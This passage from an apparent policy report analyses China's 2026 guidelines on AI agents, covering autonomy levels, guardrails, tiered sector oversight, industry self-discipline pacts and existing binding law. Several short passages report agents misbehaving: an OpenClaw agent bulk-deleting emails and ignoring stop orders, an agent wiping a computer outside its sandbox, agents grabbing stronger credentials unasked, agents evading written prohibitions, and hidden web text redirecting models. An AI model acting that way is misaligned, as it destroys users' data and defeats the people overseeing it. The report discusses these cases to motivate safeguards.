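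That last limit matters because a personal agent may hand the job to a travel agent, which uses a flight agent, which calls a payment agent. Huxiu's rule is that no agent in the chain may have more authority than the one that gave it the task. This rule is necessary but does not protect the budget by itself, because two agents with a limit of 5,000 yuan each could both obey it and together spend 10,000. The agents need to draw on one shared limit that shrinks with every purchase.

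### Who sorts the decisions

Item 6 does not specify who does this sorting. Under Item 13, platforms and service providers should have fair user agreements that define each side's rights and responsibilities. So the developer will probably choose the default settings, and the user may be able to change some of them.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, treats autonomy as a design decision of this kind. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. A simple program that runs calculations unattended all day therefore has more autonomy than a very capable agent that must consult its user before each action. The essay distinguishes five levels of autonomy by the user's role, and the table applies them to the trip.

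| Level | User's role | What happens when booking the trip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans the trip and calls on the agent for single steps |
| 2 | Collaborator | User and agent share out the steps, and the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and books, asking about preferences; the user can pause it and request changes |
| 4 | Approver | The agent does the work and the user approves certain steps, such as the payment |
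| 5 | Observer | The agent books the trip while the user watches |

These levels describe how a user works with an agent, whereas item 6 sorts individual decisions. The same agent could search for fares while the user only observes, then wait for the user's approval before paying.

The essay also separates autonomy from agency, which depends on the tools an agent has. Item 6 touches on autonomy in its decision categories, which concern when the user must be involved, and on agency in its "required permissions", which concern what the agent can do at all.

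Companies that use agents also have to decide which decisions to leave to them. Reed Smith describes draft guidance on "OpenClaw-like agents" from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, and recommends that companies define prohibited behaviour and approval procedures, and keep a register of what each agent can access and who is responsible for that agent. USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline* reports that on 1 July TC260 released a practice guideline for individuals and organizations that covers agents from assessment to decommissioning.

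More specific rules can reserve a decision for people. Shanghai's trial rules for agents that supervise government procurement, cited by Huxiu, allow an agent to assist but not to make findings or decisions in place of the legally authorized body. A mandatory national standard on the basic security of agent applications might settle further cases, but it was still being drafted in September, according to Southern Metropolis Daily's *如何管行为、管关系？* (2026).

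Twenty organizations, including Huawei, Tencent, Ant Group and Alibaba, launched a self-discipline convention on agents in November 2026, as reported in People's Daily Online's *智能体安全互联有了自律公约* (2026). It is not binding. DoNews' *智能体自律公约发布，跨系统协作重视信任与安全* (2026) suggests judging the convention by whether users know what they have authorized, whether companies keep the key records, and whether somebody can find and stop a faulty operation. These would also be reasonable tests of items 6 and 7.

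### The "Level 1, 2 and 3" table

The published text has no numbered levels and no list of forbidden decisions. A table copied across English-language websites misrepresents item 6 as sorting decisions into Levels 1, 2 and 3 and prohibiting automation at the top level.

The category of decisions reserved for the user is the closest thing to a prohibition. But item 6 gives no examples of such decisions, and reserving a decision does not stop an agent from helping with it. For example, an agent could compare three hospitals for a patient who then chooses one.

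Another difference is that the table ranks decisions by risk, while Item 6 sorts them by who makes them. The two groupings often match, but not always. Choosing between a window and an aisle seat carries almost no risk, but a traveller may well want to make that choice. Conversely, a company might let an agent make large routine payments to a supplier it has used for years.

One version of the table credits Reed Smith's client alert as a source, but the alert has no such levels and never mentions the guidelines. It states that providers of generative AI services must strictly limit high-risk uses, or prohibit them if the risks are unavoidable. The idea of a prohibited top level may have come from that passage, which concerns older rules.

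Other versions contradict the table. Waxell's *China AI Agent Rules* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells software for controlling agents, also has three tiers, but its top tier permits financial transactions and other serious actions once a human has approved them. Its middle tier covers reversible actions, which need authorization and logging, and its bottom tier covers routine work. Waxell adds that companies must document the classification and enforce it while the agent is running, and that written instructions to the model are not enough. Items 6 and 7 impose no such duties, though this may be sound engineering advice. The post recommends Waxell's own products for meeting these requirements.

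The word "tier" probably helped the mistake spread. Nair called the guidelines a "three-tier agent authorization framework", and item 11 does provide for tiered governance, but its tiers concern how strictly officials oversee different sectors. Readers also had some reason to expect a list of prohibitions, because the official from the Cyberspace Administration of China said in the press briefing that the drafters had clearly drawn the red lines for agents.

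### Item 7: rules, guardrails and records

Item 7 calls for developing "embedded rules and behavioral guardrails" to keep agents lawful in public, private and specialized environments. It defines neither term. An embedded rule is presumably part of the agent, and a guardrail could be a separate program that checks what the agent is about to do.

A rule written into the agent's instructions is weaker than a technical barrier. According to Southern Metropolis Daily, Wei Tao, the chief technology security officer of Ant Group, told a forum in Shanghai that natural-language instructions are inherently vague. He said that in one study's tests, agents could get around about 80 percent of prohibitions. Ant sells security services for agents, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, but the weakness is plausible because a hidden line on a web page can easily redirect a model.

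Huxiu describes a barrier that works independently of the model. The agent can only request an action. Separate software then checks the agent's identity, its permissions and the risk, and decides whether to allow, refuse or delay the action, ask a person, or run it in isolation. Alibaba Cloud already sells a similar product, in which a gateway intercepts the agent's calls to outside tools. Typical rules might refer any payment above 50,000 yuan to a person for review, or delay the deletion of more than 100 files by five minutes and alert an administrator.

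Such rules cover only what their drafters foresaw. *从管模型到管行为* (2026), a Chinese summary of an article by Landry Signé of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, points out that an agent can stay within its permissions and still act in unexpected ways. A travel-booking agent told to spend at most 5,000 yuan might book a flight with two overnight stops, which would break no rule but leave the traveller unhappy.

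The other half of item 7 proposes exploring blockchain and related technologies to make agents' behaviour verifiable and traceable in key applications. A blockchain is a shared ledger in which each block of entries carries a digital fingerprint of the one before, so if anyone alters an old entry, the fingerprints no longer match. If the airline, the payment company and the agent's provider all hold copies, none of them can change the record without the others being able to detect it.

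However, the ledger cannot show that an entry was true when somebody made it, and it does not stop a bad payment. If a single company runs the agent, an ordinary log that its staff cannot edit may work just as well. Permanent records also create privacy problems, so it would be safer to put only a hash of the passport transaction on the ledger and keep the data elsewhere.

In September 2026, the Cyber Security Association of China began work on two more detailed, voluntary standards with Ant Group and other companies. Under the first, which concerns identity and authorization, permissions would be activated when a task needs them and withdrawn when the task ends. The second covers agents while they run, including how to detect that an agent has drifted from what the user asked for, according to Science and Technology Daily's *当智能体自主行动，信任机制怎么建* (2026).

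### Whether the final say is real

A user can overrule an agent by refusing an action beforehand, stopping it midway or undoing it afterwards. If the agent decides on its own, the user can only stop or undo the action.

A user who is watching an agent may still be unable to stop it. According to Science and Technology Daily, a company executive connected OpenClaw to a personal mailbox in February 2026 and told it to ask before deleting or archiving anything. During the long task, the software compressed its earlier text to save space and lost the instruction, and the agent began deleting emails in bulk. The executive ordered it to stop several times without immediate effect and finally had to shut down the computer.

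The executive knew what was happening and had made a clear decision, but both the limit and the order to stop were written instructions that worked only if the agent followed them. A mail account without permission to delete would have kept the emails safe even if the agent lost track of those instructions.

Xu Ke, a professor at Tsinghua University, described a similar case at the October conference. A student told an agent to reproduce a software flaw inside a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain any damage. Li reports that the agent instead tried it on the student's work computer and wiped all the data.

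Intervention is even harder because an agent can send an email, change a record or transfer money before anyone has read the notification. Signé counts this among the basic gaps in governing agents. The guidelines offer some help by calling for tools to detect, block and recover from an agent's improper behaviour (item 2) and for review and interception by people and machines together (item 10). Automatic blocking can act in time where a person cannot, but somebody has to decide in advance when it should apply.

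A user's only real chance to decide on an irreversible action is before the agent takes it. For example, the user can't take back a passport number sent to an airline or recover a deleted file that had no backup. Read strictly, item 6 would therefore keep such actions out of the agent's autonomous category, because the user could not overrule them afterward. The guidelines do not draw this conclusion. A developer might reply that the user had the final say when setting the budget. That is fair for a plane ticket, which the user expected the agent to buy, but much less so for a deletion the user never considered.

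Advance approval is worth little unless it is specific. *Authorization you build*, a UT Austin slide deck, says an approval should cover "one exact effect to one exact state, never a goal." The system should check the conditions again when it acts and keep a receipt for every effect. If the traveller approves a refundable ticket at 4,800 yuan and the airline changes the terms a minute later, the agent should ask again, even though the new ticket is still within the budget.

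### When people stop reading the prompts

Asking the user to approve every decision may not protect their final say. Huxiu predicts that constant requests would train users to press "allow" numbly. These approvals would still create a record that the user agreed, which may suit the developer better than the user.

The number of agents adds to the problem. Zhou Zhifeng, a senior vice-president of Ant Group, told the Shanghai forum about a company with 30,000 employees and 100,000 active agents. If each agent asked for approval ten times a day, the average employee would face more than 30 requests a day. These arguments rest on design and arithmetic, not on measurements of how often people approve an agent's actions without reading them or how many harmful actions they catch.

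Approval prompts also take time. CBINEWS' *当智能体自主行动，责任该由谁承担？* (2026), an article in the Chinese trade press, argues that approval before every action would remove most of the value of autonomy, and that people should set the limits within which agents decide. Signé likewise says that overly detailed authorization cancels out the gain in efficiency, but adds that overly broad authorization leaves room for surprises.

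One option is to set spending limits, which are easy to understand and can be enforced by software. But a limit on each payment does not stop an agent from making fifty small ones, so the total needs a limit too.

Another safeguard is to make actions reversible. Huxiu recommends delays, rollback and permissions that expire, and favors withdrawing a single ability over shutting down the whole agent. If a payment goes wrong, the user could freeze payments while the agent keeps searching. But a delay only helps if somebody looks at the alert in time, and rollback cannot retrieve leaked data.

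The most promising response is for agents to ask only about steps with serious consequences. Experts at the Shanghai forum similarly called for controls that vary with the setting, but insisted that people must be able to intervene wherever essential services are at stake. But someone still has to judge which steps are serious, and a developer who wants a smooth product has a reason to choose few. In *Designing For Agentic AI*, Yocco (2026) sees trustworthiness as the product of a design process, and the wording of a prompt is part of that process. The traveller learns almost nothing from "Allow the agent to continue?" Two prompts might be enough for the Bangkok trip, one naming the company about to receive the passport data and one showing the final price and whether the ticket is refundable.

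## How oversight varies with sector and risk

For most agents, the developer decides which steps are serious enough to need the user's approval. Item 11 of the guidelines covers whole products, and in some industries it lets officials decide instead. It provides for tiered governance, under which a hospital diagnosis agent would face closer oversight than a calendar assistant.

### How item 11 works

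Item 11 sorts agents by the setting in which people use them and the harm they could do. It then describes the oversight of two groups of uses, in one sentence each.

The stricter group is "sensitive sectors and key industries", in Geopolitechs' translation. Oversight there would probably work in four steps:

1. The cyberspace authorities and the sector's own regulator decide which uses of agents to permit. A health regulator might let an agent sort patient records but not prescribe drugs.
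2. A company files the agent with a regulator, which then knows that the product exists and who answers for it. Some filing systems include a review before launch.
3. A laboratory or the regulator tests the agent against security standards.
4. If the agent later proves dangerous, the regulator orders a recall.

Item 11 introduces filing, testing and recall with the words "such as", so regulators could add other measures or leave some out. It defines none of the three, and recall is the hardest to picture for software. An agent's developer would probably switch off a function remotely, release a corrected version or pull the product from app stores, rather than ask users to bring it in as a carmaker does. These steps would not affect a copy of OpenClaw that somebody installed at home and never updated.

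Testing poses a similar problem because an agent can change after it passes. The engineer Wu Hequan told Science and Technology Daily that traditional apps have fairly fixed functions, while agents learn, change and may call on other agents. Wu wants checks before launch, audits of behaviour during use and a way to trace the causes of incidents. DoNews warns that protections that passed a test may stop working once the tools, data or business around the agent change.

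Item 11 leaves open whether an update requires a new filing or a new test. MIIT answered this for phones and other devices with built-in agents in a November 2026 notice. Manufacturers must report major changes to the ministry and have the device retested as required, according to 每日经济新闻's *工信部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026).

Oversight is lighter in "lower-risk fields such as daily entertainment and office work". For these, item 11 lists compliance self-assessment (companies check their own products), information reporting, platform governance (app stores and agent platforms set conditions) and industry self-regulation (trade bodies write rules for their members), along with better tools for evaluating agents. The sentence listing these measures does not mention a regulator.

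Item 11 has no middle tier, though many uses fall between its two groups. Agents that shop with a payment card, tutor ten-year-olds or screen job applications are riskier than a music player, but it's unclear whether they belong to a sensitive sector.

An agent's sector can also be a poor guide to the harm it could do. A hospital's agent for booking meeting rooms works in healthcare but could hardly hurt a patient. An office agent with access to the company's bank account could do a lot of damage, and the official warnings about OpenClaw covered office use for that kind of reason. Paul El Khoury, a cybersecurity vice-president at Siemens, told Science and Technology Daily that the amount of human supervision should depend on the risk of the task. That approach would suit the meeting-room agent, but sorting by sector is easier to administer because hospitals and banks already have regulators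 who know the business.

### Three products

A calendar assistant that proposes meeting times and sends invitations does office work, which item 11 lists as lower-risk, so its developer would assess the product itself and follow the rules of the stores that distribute it. But item 11 does not specify what the developer has to report, or to whom. It also does not specify whether the assistant would move to the stricter group if it could read the user's email or pay a restaurant deposit.

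A hospital diagnosis agent reads a patient's records and scans and suggests what is wrong. Geopolitechs expects such products to need strict filing, testing, certification, auditing and recall arrangements. That forecast is sensible, but item 11 doesn't mention healthcare. If regulators treat healthcare as sensitive, they will have to decide whether the agent may order tests or only make suggestions.

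They will also have to decide whether the software company or the hospital should file. In *合理配置智能体应用中网络安全保护义务*, published in the newspaper Legal Daily, Beihang University law scholar Zhao Jingwu (2026) explains that regulators used to place most duties on developers and service providers because they had the most control. With agents, harm may also come from a user who grants permissions carelessly or a third party who plants malicious content on a web page, and the causes are hard to separate. Zhao would extend security duties to the organizations that deploy agents and to their users, in proportion to the control each has. Under this proposal, a hospital that connected the agent to its patient records would carry some of the responsibility.

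A loan-approval agent checks an applicant's income and credit history, then approves or refuses the loan. Its worst failure may look like normal operation, such as wrongly refusing creditworthy people from one district. No system would crash and no data would leak, so a security test would not detect the problem. The decision categories in item 6 would also do little for the applicants, because those categories protect the agent's user, which here is the bank. Any protection for applicants would have to come from what the financial regulator permits and chooses to test.

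| Product | Settled in the guidelines | Undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar assistant | Office work counts as lower-risk and gets the lighter tools | What to report and to whom; whether access to email or payments changes the tier |
| Hospital diagnosis agent | The three bodies support mandatory standards for healthcare | Whether healthcare is a "sensitive sector"; which uses regulators permit; who files; what a recall involves |
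| Loan-approval agent | The three bodies want agents in finance | Whether finance is a "sensitive sector"; whether an agent may refuse an applicant by itself; who tests for unfair refusals |

### The claim about four sectors

The guidelines deal with mandatory standards in item 3 and with filing in item 11. The claim that filing is compulsory in healthcare, transport, the media and public security comes from confusing the two, so it can't settle the hospital case.

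A mandatory standard sets requirements for products, for example on how they protect patient data, and applies to every product in its scope whether or not a regulator knows about it. A field could therefore have either mandatory standards or filing without the other. Item 3 also only supports drafting standards, so it created no duty in May 2026, even for the four fields. These fields are examples, since both Sinocism and Geopolitechs translate the passage with "such as".

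The mistaken reading would also oddly require a filing for a newspaper's agent but not for a loan-approval agent, since finance is not one of the four sectors.

Other people have made their own lists of sensitive fields, and they differ.

| Source | Fields | Purpose of the list |
|---|---|---|
| Item 3 | Healthcare, transport, media, public security | Examples of where mandatory standards should apply |
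| Geopolitechs | Finance, healthcare, government services, courts, transport, energy, public security | A forecast of where market access will get harder |
| Grading guide of June 2026 | Government services, finance, healthcare | Extra security requirements in a voluntary guide |

Healthcare is the only field on all three lists. A company with a diagnosis agent can therefore reasonably prepare for the stricter tier, while one that sells agents to newspapers or power companies has much less basis for predicting which tier will apply.

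### What the authorities had published by December 2026

By early December 2026 there was no sign of a national list of sensitive sectors, a filing procedure written for item 11, or a recall of an agent. Sector regulators may have given hospitals or banks unpublished instructions, as reportedly happened when state-owned companies received notices about OpenClaw.

National plans from the autumn include further work on oversight. On 23 October, Xinhua reported that the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, the Communist Party's top body for internet policy, had issued an informatization plan for the five-year period to 2030. According to Zhao Jingwu, writing on 4 December, the plan aims to set up a system for assessing security risks in key fields and to improve the assessment and filing of agents, models that run on devices, and services that imitate human personality. Three weeks earlier,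 the NDRC had listed better governance rules among its tasks for the same period, according to CCTV's *“十五五”时期我国将深化拓展“人工智能+”行动* (2026).

Regulators already had some filing for agents, as the word "improve" suggests. Xinhua reported that phone assistants from Xiaomi, Samsung and ByteDance's Doubao had gone through filing in Beijing by October. Item 11 would seem to leave everyday consumer products like these largely to self-assessment, but existing filing duties come from older binding rules that don't follow its division into sensitive and lower-risk fields. A calendar assistant might therefore have to go through filing because of the model it uses, whatever its tier.

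There are also precedents for deciding where AI may be used within a sector. *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sets out the CAC's basic rules for government offices that use AI models. The CAC encourages offices to use AI for paperwork, surveillance and predicting events such as natural disasters. It warns them against adopting models haphazardly and urges lower levels of government to share the systems of higher levels, but it does not explain how to choose a model. Shanghai's trial rules on agents in government procurement are closer to what item 11 requires, because they separate permitted uses from prohibited ones.

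### The grading guide of June 2026

The most detailed attempt to match security to risk came from outside the three bodies. On 10 June 2026, Xinhuanet, the state news agency's website, published a security grading guide for assistant-type agents. It wrote the guide with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under MIIT, and other organizations. According to Xinhua, the guide has five levels, each with stronger protection than the one below.

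| Level | Name | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Basic | Meets the industry's minimum compliance requirements |
| L2 | Advanced | Adds auditing and withstands routine risks |
| L3 | Autonomous | Covers the agent's whole life and withstands medium to high risks |
| L4 | Collaborative | Secures work across several agents, devices and organizations |
| L5 | Self-governing | Has layered defences and traceable audits, and withstands advanced, persistent attacks |

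These levels grade how well the product is protected, with higher numbers meaning better protection. They are unrelated to the invented "Level 1, 2 and 3" table that websites attribute to item 6. An expert who worked on the guide said companies, government bodies and individuals could use the levels to choose a product suited to the risk of their setting.

The choice may be harder than that, because the names of the levels mix the strength of the protection with the type of agent. A calendar assistant that schedules meetings with other people's assistants works across organizations, which is an L4 concern, although the worst likely outcome is a missed meeting. A diagnosis agent that runs on a single hospital computer needs no such cooperation but could cause a patient's death.

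The technical requirements cover the agent's work from input to cooperation with other agents. The agent must resist hidden instructions in what it reads, keep conversations separate in an encrypted memory, and use outside tools only through a gateway that grants the minimum permission. It should act inside a sandbox, with a person reviewing high-risk operations. Evaluators assign a level after reviewing documents, checking settings and trying to break in. These requirements and tests are far more concrete than items 8 and 9 of the guidelines, and they would catch several weaknesses that officials had found in OpenClaw.

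The guide also sets extra requirements for three fields, two of which cover products discussed above. In healthcare, an agent's advice may not replace a licensed doctor, so a diagnosis agent could suggest a diagnosis but not decide on one. Patient data must also be strictly isolated. In finance, a person must review any operation on funds, and every transaction must be traceable from beginning to end. Paying out a loan is plainly an operation on funds, but refusing one may not be, in which case the agent could turn an applicant away without anybody looking at the case. In government services, data may not leave the organization's own systems, and the agent needs human checks and a review for "ideological security".

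Compliance is voluntary, although a reviewer quoted by Xinhua called the guide a yardstick for market access and supervision. Xinhuanet has an interest in the guide's success. The report on its site recommends building assistants on an authoritative knowledge base, presents Xinhua's news and policy texts as suitable for this, and announces that Xinhuanet will help develop the evaluation system. This interest doesn't make the security requirements wrong, but a hospital could meet those on patient data without buying anything from Xinhua.

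### Beijing's plan

Four departments of Beijing's city government, led by its development and reform commission, issued ten measures on agents in the autumn of 2026. One aim of the measures is to "explore" a mechanism for tiered supervision. Xinhua's report of 15 October gives no sectors, criteria or date for this mechanism. Most of the other measures promote the industry, with support of up to 30 million yuan for qualifying projects.

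Beijing's actions matter beyond the city because so many large AI developers are there. By October, its regulators had completed filings for 259 large models and registered 195 AI products. Doubao alone had more than 382 million monthly users. Li Degang, deputy director of the city's internet information office, said usage on this scale required the government to offer its services early. The city plans to open shared facilities where developers can test their agents against attacks, and to support AI models that check other AI models.

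Chinese authorities have also shown that they can remove products without a tiered system. In a 2026 campaign against abuses of AI applications, they dealt with or took down 2,337 accounts and 57 apps and deleted about 92,800 pieces of content. Taking an app down has some of the effect of a recall. But the campaign targeted rule-breaking accounts and content, which differ from an agent that gives bad medical advice by mistake.

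### Testing and credit in the lighter tier

Items 12 to 14 contain most of the oversight measures for products that no regulator examines in advance, although they are not limited to those products. Item 12 encourages independent firms to test agents for function, performance, quality and compliance. The results are meant to give users "references for selecting agents", as consumer tests do. Passing is not a licence requirement, so a calendar assistant that failed could stay on sale.

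Item 12 also calls for testers and certifiers to recognize each other's results, so a small developer would pay for one test instead of several. But developers would then have a reason to choose the most lenient tester, since its certificate would count as much as a strict one's. Item 12 doesn't provide for anyone to check the testers.

It also calls for services that monitor risks and warn about them. On 6 November, the China Academy of Industrial Internet, a state research institute, published warnings on ten risks of using agents. One is that an agent finds and uses a more powerful credential without asking the user, then carries on with the task. People's Daily Online's *手机里预装的智能体要“持证上岗”了* (2026) quotes the institute as saying that such behaviour leaves no approval record. A company that assessed itself by checking only its approval records would therefore find nothing wrong. It would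 also need a separate log of what the agent did.

Self-assessment is also weak because the company checking the product profits from its launch. Item 14 partly addresses this through credit evaluation, in which industry organizations would rate companies on their conduct, including whether they abuse technology, push users into purchases, advertise falsely or conceal defects. A bad rating could matter if platforms or large customers consulted it. For example, an agent store might refuse a developer that had hidden a security flaw.

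Participation is voluntary, and the companies most likely to hide a flaw have the least reason to join. The guidelines don't specify who assigns ratings, what scale to use or how to contest a rating. An industry body could probably expel a member or publicize its misconduct, but not fine it.

### The industry pacts

Item 13 encourages trade associations and large companies to write rules for themselves, and by November they had produced at least three sets. The Internet Society of China, an industry association, released the first set, on personal information, on 13 July. The 31 initial signatories include Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance's cloud business Volcengine, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026). The food-delivery company Meituan also signed.

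The pact covers how agents collect, process and use personal data. Wei Ran, CAICT's chief engineer, said companies must control risks at every stage from collection through storage to processing, according to 凤凰网科技's *《智能体个人信息保护自律公约》发布 连尚集团等31家企业为首批签署方* (2026). For a calendar assistant, personal data would presumably include the names and addresses of everyone its user meets, most of whom never consented to its use. Neither report mentions a penalty for breaking the pact. Any company that misused personal data could still face action under privacy law, whether or not it had signed.

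An everyday assistant can move into finance by making payments, which a second pact covers. The Payment and Clearing Association of China published it on 24 August. Members must handle complaints and give customers a convenient way to look up information and switch off agent payments, according to TMTPost's *中国支付清算协会发布《智能体支付应用自律公约》* (2026). They may not restrict customers' choice through exclusive deals, forced bundling or low-price subsidies. The off switch is the most useful of these provisions for someone who wants an agent to compare prices but never buy.

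The November convention is broader. CAICT and 19 other organizations launched it on 4 November at the World Internet Conference, an annual summit in Wuzhen, eastern China. Besides the large platforms, the founders include the phone makers Honor, OPPO and Xiaomi and the security companies Qi An Xin, Sangfor and 360. The China Federation of Internet Societies organized the work. 快科技's *国内头部20家单位联手！《智能体发展自律公约》正式发布* (2026) presents the convention as a direct response to the guidelines' call for self-discipline.

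It has eight measures, several of them about connections between different companies' agents. On security, the founders promise to develop risk assessment, monitoring during operation, behaviour controls and an automatic cut-off for abnormal activity. They will "strive" to ensure that models and add-ons come from reliable sources, and will share information about risks. On governance, they promise to work on compliance testing and to resist the use of agents for exploitative algorithms and illicit business, as quoted in 每日经济新闻's *华为、阿里等20家单位：共同抵制利用智能体实施算法压榨、黑灰产等行为* (2026).

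The self-discipline convention is only a pledge and sets no technical threshold that an agent could fail, although ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) describes its aim as setting national standards. Its founders have agreed to accept supervision by industry organizations and the public, but the published accounts mention no fine, expulsion or compensation.

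| Pact | Who joined | Main promises | Reported consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information, July | 31 companies at the start | Control of risks from collection to processing | None |
| Agent payments, August | Members of the payment association | Complaint handling, an off switch, no forced bundling | None |
| Wuzhen convention, November | 20 founding organizations | Risk assessment, monitoring, automatic cut-off, shared warnings | Supervision by industry bodies and the public |

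The pacts may still change behaviour. The same large companies run the app stores, cloud platforms and payment systems that smaller developers depend on, and could write these promises into their terms. Small developers that never signed would then have to comply or lose access. CAICT's involvement also gives MIIT an early view of what companies consider feasible, and the pledges could later become standards. But pledges to "strive" and "develop" are hard to break. A signatory could release an agent with no automatic cut-off and still be keeping its pledge, as long as it was developing one.

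### Vague tiers or adjustable ones

Developers have good reason to complain that item 11 is vague. Geopolitechs expects companies in sensitive fields to need safety designs, test records, outside evaluations and traceable logs before they can sell. A start-up has to budget for these requirements before it builds the product, which it cannot do without knowing which tier applies, while Tencent can afford to prepare for the strict tier regardless. Because item 11 is vague, two provinces could also treat the same diagnosis agent differently.

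The case for leaving the tiers open is that agents are changing too fast for a fixed list. Zhao Jingwu notes that the industry's technology, business models and division of labour have yet to settle, and that the new risks differ in kind from those of earlier digital products. OpenClaw, for example, had not been released in October 2025, and anyone writing a list then might well have treated a free program on a home computer as harmless.

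A rigid list of sectors would create its own problems. If every healthcare agent had to be filed with regulators, a clinic might give up on using one for appointment reminders, and developers would describe their medical products as office software.

These are good reasons to revise a list often, but not to go without one. Regulators could publish a provisional list with worked examples and update it every year. They could also begin by listing particular actions, such as prescribing a drug or refusing a loan, which change much more slowly than the software that performs them. Either approach would keep most of the flexibility and give a start-up a rough idea of how it would be regulated.

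Geopolitechs sums up China's approach as "deploy first, govern along the way." That suits the calendar assistant, whose mistakes do little harm and are easy for companies to notice and correct. It is riskier for the loan agent, because rejected applicants rarely find out why, and riskiest for the diagnosis agent, because its errors could harm patients before regulators decide what to permit. Hospitals and banks have older rules to follow in the meantime, so the gap in oversight is smaller than item 11 alone suggests.

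## The binding laws that already apply to agents

The guidelines carry no penalties, but Chinese law already regulates online services that handle personal data, rank options or generate text, as agents do. These rules mostly govern what a service stores and what it shows people, so they address data leaks, such as an agent revealing a passport number, better than mistaken actions, such as booking the wrong flight.

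The table lists the seven main sets of rules, with fines in yuan.

| Rules | Trigger | Main duties | Regulators | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law, as amended from January 2026 | Running a network or online service | Secure the system, keep logs, fix flaws | CAC, MIIT, police | 10,000–50,000 at first; up to 500,000 after a refusal to correct or actual harm; up to 10 million in the gravest cases (Art. 61) |
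| Personal Information Protection Law, 2021 | Handling personal data | Have consent or another legal basis; get separate consent for sensitive data | CAC and sector regulators | Up to 1 million after a refusal to correct; in serious cases up to 50 million or 5% of the previous year's turnover (Art. 66) |
| Recommendation algorithm provisions, 2022 | Using algorithms to generate, push, rank or filter content | Offer an off switch for personalization; file influential algorithms | CAC, MIIT, police, market regulator | 10,000–100,000 for a refusal or a serious breach (Art. 31) |
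| Synthetic media provisions, 2023 | Generating or altering text, sound, images or video | Label content; verify users' identity | CAC, MIIT, police | None of its own; other laws apply |
| Generative AI measures, 2023 | Offering generated content to the public in China | Keep content lawful; assess and file the service | CAC and six other bodies | Suspension of the service, but no fine of its own (Art. 21) |
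| Labelling measures, September 2025 | Putting AI-generated content online | Add a visible label and hidden metadata | CAC, MIIT, police, broadcasting regulator | None of its own; other rules apply |
| Personified-interaction measures, July 2026 | Offering continuous emotional interaction with a humanlike character | Prevent dependence; protect minors; assess safety | CAC, NDRC, MIIT, police and others | 10,000–100,000; 100,000–200,000 if people's life or health suffers (Art. 30) |

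### Security and personal data

The amended Cybersecurity Law has a new article on AI, Article 20, but it covers only what the state does, so a company cannot break it. Under the article, as translated by Cowhig (2026) in *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law*, the state supports AI research, improves ethical norms and strengthens "risk monitoring and assessment and security supervision". Zou Xuegeng, a law professor whose commentary Cowhig translates, sees the article as a statutory basis for principles that were previously scattered across ministry rules.

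The fines are for breaching the law's general duties. A cloud company that left its customers' agents open to the internet might get a warning and a fine of up to 50,000 yuan, or up to 500,000 yuan if somebody broke in. The maximum fine of 10 million yuan is for disasters, such as a failure that knocks out the main functions of critical infrastructure.

For most agent developers, the Personal Information Protection Law could be more expensive. Its best-known penalty, a fine of up to 5 percent of turnover, applies only to serious cases, which the law does not define, and only a provincial or higher authority can impose it. The managers responsible can also be fined up to 1 million yuan each.

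This law also affects how an agent asks for permission. It treats bank details, location histories and all data on children under 14 as sensitive, and a company that relies on consent to process such data must get separate consent for that purpose. A single checkbox at installation is unlikely to be enough for an agent that later reads its user's bank statements. The law also bars companies that use personal data for automated decisions from charging some customers unreasonably different prices.

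### Algorithms and generated content

The provisions on recommendation algorithms apply, for example, to an agent that picks three flights out of two hundred. Its developer must let users switch off personalized recommendations and may not design algorithms that lure them into addiction or overspending. If the service can shape public opinion or mobilize people, the developer must also file the algorithm within ten working days of launch. This test is vague enough for regulators to apply it to almost any popular assistant.

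The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023) cover services that offer generated text, images, audio or video to the public in China. They exempt companies and research institutes that use the technology without offering it to the public. A warehouse agent that only a factory's staff use is therefore outside the measures, even if its mistakes do more damage than a chatbot's.

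The draft of these measures included fines and the power to end a service permanently, but regulators removed both from the final text, as PwC's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023) explains. Where no other law provides a penalty, officials first order a correction and can suspend the service if the company refuses or the breach is serious. For a product with millions of users, a suspension could harm the company more than a 100,000-yuan fine.

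The *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis of Internet Information Services* (2022) cover synthetic media, including cloned voices. A developer that lets users edit a real person's face or voice must prompt them to obtain that person's separate consent.

The labelling measures add details on how to mark generated content. The CAC and three other bodies issued them with a notice instead of a signed order, so despite their title they are probably a regulatory document, like the guidelines. But they came out with a mandatory national standard, which companies have to follow. The labels apply to content, so an agent's spoken advice needs a label but an order it places with a shop does not, and the shop may have no way of telling that its customer was software.

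### Item 5 and emotional dependence

Item 5 of the guidelines covers social values and ethics. According to China Policy's summary, it bars agents from exploiting "data dominance" or humanlike techniques to spread harmful values or take advantage of people through algorithms. "Data dominance" presumably means that a service has far more information about its users than they have about it. For example, an agent with access to someone's messages could detect a recent divorce and use it to time a suggestion for an expensive holiday. The summary also lists safeguards against addiction and emotional dependence among minors and the elderly.

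The personified-interaction measures regulate much of the same conduct in far more detail, as a Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa (2026) shows.

| Concern in item 5 | What the measures require |
|---|---|
| Manipulation | No psychological manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions and harms their rights (Art. 8) |
| Addiction and dependence | No excessive flattery that induces dependence (Art. 8); a reminder after every two hours of continuous use (Art. 18); an easy exit (Art. 19) |
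| Minors | No virtual partners or relatives; a parent's consent for users under 14; a minors' mode with limits on time and spending (Art. 14) |
| The elderly | Guidance on healthy use, prominent risk warnings and prompt answers to requests for help (Art. 15) |

Older people get much weaker protection than minors. A company may not sell a 16-year-old a virtual girlfriend, but it may sell one to a lonely 80-year-old widower if it displays warnings. The measures even encourage companionship services for the elderly (Article 6). The weaker protection is defensible, because adults can choose their own companions and some of these services may help them. But a warning is unlikely to help a user who already trusts the character more than the company behind it.

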